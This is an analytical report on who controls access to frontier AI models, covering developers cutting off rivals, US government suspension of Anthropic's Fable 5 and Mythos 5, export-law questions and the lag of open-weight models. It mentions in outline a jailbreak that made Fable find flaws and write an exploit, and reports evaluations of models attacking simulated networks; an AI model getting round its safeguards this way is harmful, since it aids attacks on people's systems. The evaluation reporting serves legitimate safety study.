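In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its Claude 3 models from the coding tool, which competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Reports had just emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic first said it wanted to save capacity for sustainable partnerships, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason, adding that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

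Kaplan also mentioned limited compute, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity. Windsurf's users could still use Claude through their own accounts, and the company offered them Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and another coding company took over the rest of the company.

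Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces a Wired report in which Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared the two companies' models on coding, writing and responses to dangerous requests. OpenAI called such comparisons standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

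Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Outsiders need to use a developer's models to check its safety claims. But the same test can show a competitor both where the tested model is unsafe and where the competitor's own model needs to improve, so Anthropic has to decide which purpose a test serves. The company did not clarify how the exception would apply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

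In January 2026 Anthropic stopped staff at Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes an email from xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who expected "a hit on productivity" but also a push to develop xAI's own coding models. Losing access can slow a competitor in the short run and give it a reason to become independent.

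OpenAI used the same tactic in September 2026, when it decided to remove its models from Cursor's standard menu. An OpenAI executive said the decision was mainly a matter of trust, according to The State of AI. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but Cursor lost its contractual access to future models such as Astra. IDC (2026) judged that the move strengthened OpenAI's Codex and gave Musk's SpaceX more reason to combine Cursor with its Grok models.

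Anthropic, by contrast, promised more compute to support Claude inside Cursor. IDC attributes the alliance partly to compute, and Anthropic was by then renting data centres from Musk's companies. Its treatment of those companies changed along with its commercial position between January and September, which suggests that competitors' access depends heavily on what they can offer in return.

None of these customers lost all access to frontier models. Windsurf could use Gemini, and OpenAI and xAI had models of their own. These cases show that developers will refuse access to competitors and can do so quickly. A refusal would be more serious if only one company had a model good enough for the customer's work.

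### Do safety reasons serve commercial ends?

Critics suspect that developers cite safety to justify restrictions that mainly protect their business. The competitor cases offer little direct support for this, because Anthropic openly gave commercial and contractual reasons. Project Glasswing is a better test. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, and offering it free by invitation may win large customers. Developers also have a legal incentive to prefer a safety explanation. 龙's summary of reporting by The Information, *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, points out that a dominant seller that withholds its technology to hold back competitors could face a major antitrust investigation.

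However, Anthropic gave Mythos to Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, and it would probably not have done so if its main aim had been to keep rivals from using the model. This evidence is limited because both companies also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Google is a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI, which had no such ties, was not among the named partners.

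Another test is whether the restrictions a developer imposes on others also apply to its own products. 龙 notes that Anthropic and OpenAI need not weaken the models inside their own products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. Outside companies can apply to build defensive products on the model, but only if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. If Claude Security gives its customers more freedom than these rules allow, safety is a poor explanation for the difference. If it has the same limits, the rule looks fair, although Anthropic still decides which competing products to approve.

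It also matters when the restrictions end. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping Mythos from ordinary customers will protect very little. Anthropic has so far loosened its rules as its safeguards improved, which fits the safety explanation, but it could also have done so because it had obtained more compute and wanted more customers. Internal forecasts could help distinguish these explanations, particularly if they showed that staff had recommended a wider release on safety grounds and executives had refused for business reasons.

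Rejected applications would probably provide the strongest evidence. An independent auditor could compare the developer's competitors with other applicants that have similar security records and intended uses. If competitors were refused much more often, that would suggest a commercial motive. The auditor could make the same comparison for account closures, since a developer that mainly fears the copying of dangerous abilities should act just as firmly against a customer that poses no commercial threat.

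The restriction on copying serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic has warned that a model trained on Claude's outputs could inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Such a copy could also take customers from Anthropic. A former Anthropic researcher called it basically impossible to prevent this copying completely. That weakens the safety case for an expensive ban, but delaying copies would still give defenders time to repair software.

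Supporters of the restrictions reply that a public release in April would have helped attackers, and for Mythos Preview this argument is convincing. The model could write working attacks with little or no human help. Six weeks after the announcement, maintainers had fixed only about 2% of the serious flaws that Anthropic thought it had found in its scan of open-source software. Anyone with unrestricted access could have searched for the rest. Even if Anthropic also had commercial motives, holding the model back probably prevented some attacks.

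This reply does not settle how many defenders should have had access. Anthropic could have admitted more of them after identity checks, as OpenAI did that month, although OpenAI's experience is an imperfect guide because Anthropic reports that Mythos was the strongest model on two tests of writing exploits. The danger of cyberattacks also does not explain why other customers should go without a model's help in unrelated work. The April restriction denied them Mythos Preview's help with ordinary programming, including many tasks at which it was the best model yet. Anthropic later solved much of this problem by selling Fable, which gives the public most of the model's abilities and limits the dangerous ones to customers Anthropic has vetted.

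## How governments took part in deciding who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first trusted users themselves. Less than three months after Project Glasswing began, the US government was helping them choose the users. On 26 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a list of organisations that could use its strongest model. The same day, OpenAI released a new model only to customers the government had approved.

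The Trump administration had opposed controls on AI models, but changed its mind after Mythos because foreign militaries could use such a model for cyberattacks. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the White House was considering an executive order.

The government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. In March a judge granted it a preliminary injunction, according to Lawfare. Because of this dispute, some people suspected retaliation when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June.

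### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then offer them to the government for up to 30 days before release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

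The order ruled out using this process to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the process voluntary in form but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

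The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but at least one outside expert agreed with the conclusion. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*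 (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

Officials may have had another concern besides the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better safeguards on Fable would not have addressed that concern.

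After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He kept the power to change the list at any time, according to The State of AI. He did not mention Fable, the version with more safeguards, so for several days no customers could use it while some could use Mythos. This made some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos.

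The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

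Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners while the government tested the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

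OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). About 20 customers received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's own threshold for serious cyber risk.

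The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

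The table shows which customers could use the three models.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public | Not yet released |
| 12 June | None | None | Not yet released |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | None | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | The same US organisations, with talks on adding others | The public | About 20 approved customers |
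| 9 July | The same, with talks continuing | The public | The public |

### Treating the use of a model as an export

The June letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. It does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public rule.

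Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

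Applying either of these to a person typing questions into a hosted model was new. Export law does cover more than shipping goods. Giving controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", which is how the letter could apply to Anthropic's own engineers. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code, and a Fable user receives only answers.

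Mayer Brown also points out that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. It adds that the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote use. Its sponsors presumably thought the department lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

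The government's position is easier to defend if the control was aimed at what the models could produce. If Mythos writes a working attack on a power company's software and sends it to someone abroad, something dangerous has crossed the border. That reasoning doesn't apply to a foreign lawyer who uses Fable to draft a contract. If the department can treat all remote use as an export, it could require licences for foreign customers of almost any American AI service.

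Legion LegalTech, a California firm that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, was in roughly that position. It depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority and that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing.

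Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. No court had decided whether using a model from abroad is an export, so the department could make the same claim again.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished rules

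In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to deal with software flaws. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One person familiar with the matter said Gold Eagle would become the central body for these decisions, according to a summary by Quartz (2026). The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve private companies' releases.

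Both accounts could be accurate. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to submit a list of partners. But both companies had just seen the government force a model off the market three days after its launch, and Lutnick could do it again. A developer in that position will probably treat a request as an instruction.

The evidence that the government chose customers in June is strong, and includes Lutnick's own list and Altman's memo to his staff. The claim about Gold Eagle's permanent role is less certain because it depends on anonymous sources.

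The agencies finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The White House previewed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, which was still secret that month according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

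The rules for customers were also unclear. The "trusted partner" programme gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but companies did not know how the government chose members.

In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump said it would consult groups including AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the Force had started a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure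 to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The 120 days run until about mid-February 2027. In early December 2026, the government's role still depended mainly on voluntary commitments and the threat of another letter, because Congress had not passed any of the bills on the subject. Developers were again handling most applications themselves, although the government still helped review those for Anthropic's highest-risk tier.

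### Two other models of state control

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, which it defined by the compute used to train them. The rule did not apply to models whose weights were already public.

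The rule was public, so developers could work out whether it applied to them and plan accordingly. It also controlled model weights rather than use of the models, so a customer in Toronto would not have lost their account. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department that had issued the rule imposed a stricter control on two models, privately and without notice.

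The Diffusion Rule also had serious drawbacks. It would have restricted chip sales to much of the world, including many countries friendly to the United States, whereas the June directive affected one company for less than three weeks. A published threshold also becomes less useful over time. Compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, and a rule based on it could not have addressed a newly discovered jailbreak.

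Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The government is mainly concerned with what these services tell people and does not usually choose their customers. The rules do not cover companies that use a model only internally or offer it only abroad.

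Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers*, published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both tightening their hold on frontier models. China's hold is weaker in one way, because its leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing can't withdraw weights once they are published. To gain the power that Lutnick used in June, Beijing would first have to stop developers from publishing their next models.

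### The security case for intervening

Governments have good reasons not to leave these decisions to developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is accurate, foreign intelligence services would want it. Mayer Brown criticizes the letter's legal reasoning but accepts that the public record supports the department's fear of those services. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended.

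A government may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign agencies are trying to get access and through which companies. It can't always reveal this without exposing its sources. The South Korean case could be an example, since a developer might see a telecommunications operator as an ordinary customer. Developers also lose revenue when they hold a model back, so they aren't neutral judges of whether it is safe to sell.

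The timing of the June directive is also easier to defend than its critics allow. Officials had a report that the safeguards had failed on a model released to the public three days earlier, and they could not immediately know the extent of the failure. Waiting risked irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital, while Anthropic could restore a suspended model later. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration's methods, acknowledges that the intervention may have been legitimate.

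Anthropic expects that people will find some jailbreaks in every model, so a government that suspends a model for each one would stop all releases. Governments need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique added nothing that weaker public models lacked. If officials had checked that first, which might have taken a few days, they would have had little reason to suspend Fable.

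Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The directive barred the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access, but not American criminals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a crisis. It adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow development of the next one.

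Some of Trump's supporters objected for a different reason. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that limiting access departed from a strategy of beating China through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The restriction on GPT-5.6 looks better by comparison. The government acted before anyone depended on the model, it tested the model, and the public got access 13 days later. If officials can usually finish their tests that quickly, checking a model that might help attackers is worth the delay.

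### Appeals, reasons and favoured firms

A customer refused by Anthropic can normally go to OpenAI, but a government can block access to both companies' models at once. In late June, a European bank could not buy access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. It could still buy access to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so its loss was limited. The loss would have been much greater if the newest models had been far ahead of the older ones.

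In principle, people have more protection against a government than against a company. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and courts can order officials to explain their decisions. The injunction in the Pentagon dispute shows that this protection can work.

Court review hardly worked at all in the export case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so challengers are left with narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. It would need the government's goodwill for its next model, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the talks. Its customers had more reason to sue, but the suspension ended before a court could rule. The government could repeatedly avoid a ruling by keeping each restriction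 short.

Organisations that never appeared on a list are in an even weaker position. They may not know anyone considered them, and without published criteria they can't show they met the standard. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how an administration could abuse such a system. Before an election, it could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one developer's model while approving another from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical. There is no public evidence that anything like them has happened,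 though the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

The administration's hostility toward Anthropic may have affected how abruptly officials acted, but on balance it doesn't explain the policy as a whole. The administration was already fighting the company in court, and it ordered Anthropic to act but only asked OpenAI. However, Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not, which could explain the harsher method. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and the National Security Agency reportedly kept using Mythos with help from Anthropic's engineers.

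Large firms in general benefited more clearly. Approved customers received new models before their competitors did, and all the organisations on the June list were American. Developers that saw the review framework in August could prepare for it, while the others had to guess what the government would ask for.

Small developers would also struggle to match the commitments Anthropic made to get its models back. Anthropic promised the government early access to important models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of compute. A start-up might not have the staff to work alongside government testers for a month, or the money to wait that long before selling anything. Publishing the framework would at least let smaller developers see what to prepare for, and the government could still keep its cyber tests classified.

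## Open-weight models and rivals as ways around a gatekeeper

On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model that scores about as high on a general index as Fable 5. The US government had forced Fable 5 off the market in June. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts 175 days between the two models' releases. A law firm that lost Fable 5 in June could now download a rough equivalent that neither Amazon nor the government can switch off. But a security team trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do would have needed it much sooner.

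### How capability spreads

Rivals often reach the same result by themselves. *Kimi K3*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes Beijing-based Moonshot AI's July 2026 model to good execution in areas that every developer already works on, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has worked on its GLM models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry has on a comparable line, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in 2021. An American developer can do very little about this kind of progress beyond keeping quiet about what its models can do, so that rivals learn later what is possible. Its government can also restrict chip sales.

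A developer has more control over its methods, because it can stop publishing them, but it can't erase what its staff know. A researcher who changes employers also remembers which ideas failed, and that can save the new employer months of expensive experiments.

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. For a programming problem, the follower might collect several solutions, keep the ones that pass its tests, and train on those. This takes much less compute than having a weak model find good solutions by trial and error. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, and it learns only what appears in the answers to its prompts.

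Developers can slow distillation by limiting usage, checking identities and hiding the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. A rival can respond by spreading its requests over many accounts or going through resellers. A developer can rule out distillation only by denying outsiders all access to the model, which also means giving up the revenue from selling that access.

Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. Kimi K3 did much worse on cyberattacks than on general tests, and The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why. A model that refuses to write attacks may give a model distilled from it few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards slow the spread of dangerous skills even when they don't stop other skills from being copied. Any delay was short in this case, since Z.ai had a model with strong attack skills within weeks.

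Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities, and the leading developer has no say in whether a rival does so. The leader may still keep an advantage that others can't gain through any of these routes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their own users. A company that gives its weights away may never see such feedback.

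### Cheaper computation helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread widely while the same few investors stay in front. As chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing, the cost of training a model to a given level falls. More organisations can then afford that level, which the paper calls the access effect. Everyone's money also goes further, so the largest investors can use the savings to train something better, which the paper calls the performance effect.

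Suppose the effective computing a dollar buys triples each year. One company spends $1 billion on each model and another spends $10 million. The table shows how much effective computing each company gets per model, where one unit is the amount $1 million buys at the start.

| Year | Large investor | Small investor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 270 |
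| 4 | 81,000 | 810 |
| 5 | 243,000 | 2,430 |

The small investor passes the large one's original level early in the fifth year, but the large investor still has 100 times as much effective computing at that point. If the large investor also increases its spending, the ratio grows.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and should therefore test their models carefully and share what they find. They also say governments should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defences or, in some cases, to slow its spread.

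Real followers have needed far less than four years. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one eighty-sixth of the computing that xAI had used for Grok 4 less than seven months earlier. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch's general index. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI seems to have used its chips inefficiently, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher with perhaps an eighth as much computing. But Moonshot used less than a tenth of the computing of even GPT-5 and scored almost as high. Falling chip prices can't explain much of that difference in half a year, so most of it must come from better methods, whether Moonshot's own or learned from others.

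### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first general release of a closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights become public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released the equally good Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the meantime. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody does, so a comparison made just after a big open-weight release makes it look shorter than it usually is.

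Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag is four months. This test favours open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of recalculations with resampled data. If it must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so these figures don't suggest that open-weight models are steadily catching up.

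The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch also thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

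The lag is probably longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on a network attack. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

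In Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity. The estimate uses an index that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch built the first version of the index in June from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw.

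| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private tests | 4–6 and 8–10 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
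| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two cybersecurity figures use different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew over the summer. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was still six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Given the two figures, the low end of that range now looks about right.

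### The government test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran two main tests on Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a complete attack. The second, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

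| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control to run its own code | None | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders, especially on the most serious kind of exploit. But it did complete one network attack, and the evaluators concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once somebody gets it into the network and directs it to attack. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks.

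The simulated network was easier than most real ones in some ways. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the evaluators did. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wide.

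### Models that never appear in the comparison

All these lags start from a closed model's release date or from tests of models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, if Anthropic's staff had used Fable 5.1 for two months before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind Anthropic on the day its weights came out. Moonshot presumably also used its model internally before release, and a fair comparison would subtract that time.

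Models that developers never release are a bigger problem for measuring the lag. If a leading company stopped selling new models but kept improving the ones it used itself, open-weight models would gradually catch up with the last model it had sold. The measured lag would shrink to nothing while the real lag grew. A small public lag is therefore good evidence about what customers can get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about how far ahead a developer is.

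### When a few months matter

For most office work, a lag of months is harmless. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less. A company that uses AI to sort invoices gains little from a better model, so if a developer refused to serve it, the company could switch to another model with little loss, and the developer would lose a customer.

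A lag can decide the outcome when only the first to finish gets the reward, as with a mathematical proof or a patent. It also matters in contests such as trading or war, where an adversary's better model makes one's own less useful. If AI speeds up the leader's research, a lag of the same few months can mean a growing difference in capability.

In cybersecurity, an attacker often needs only a model that is capable enough for a particular attack. Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a frontier model. The months before GLM-5.3's release helped defenders who used them to fix software and shorten the wait for updates, but that head start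 is now over for this kind of attack.

### How dependable open weights are

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few can run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips just to load the model. Even Moonshot, its developer, ran short of chips. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

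Most users will therefore rent the model from a company that hosts it. They still have more freedom than Anthropic's customers, because several hosts can offer the same weights and users can switch between them. Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A hospital could run such a model on its own premises, where nobody outside the hospital could withdraw it or read the prompts.

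The supply of new weights is less secure. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from a few Chinese companies, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Giving weights away makes sense for a company that lacks the chips to serve its customers or wants to become known abroad, but less so once it has plenty of chips and paying users. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest Qwen models only as a hosted service. If the others followed, everyone could keep using the existing models, but these would fall further behind every month. Users would also struggle to build successors, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data.

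Z.ai temporarily acted as a gatekeeper for GLM-5.3. In August it gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed publishing the weights to complete its safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By late September anyone could download them. The delay was probably sensible, but it shows that users of open-weight models depend on the developer's decision until the weights are released.

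Governments could also forbid their use. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A narrower restriction could have much the same effect. If the government barred Chinese models from federal contract work, for example, a company with some federal contracts might drop them entirely rather than run two sets of models.

Such a company would lose some protection against its other suppliers. OpenAI decided in September to cut Cursor off from future models, but no competitor can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded. American replacements exist, but they are further behind the frontier. By Raschka's measure, Ergo trails it by 177 days, so a company that replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would fall almost three months further behind.

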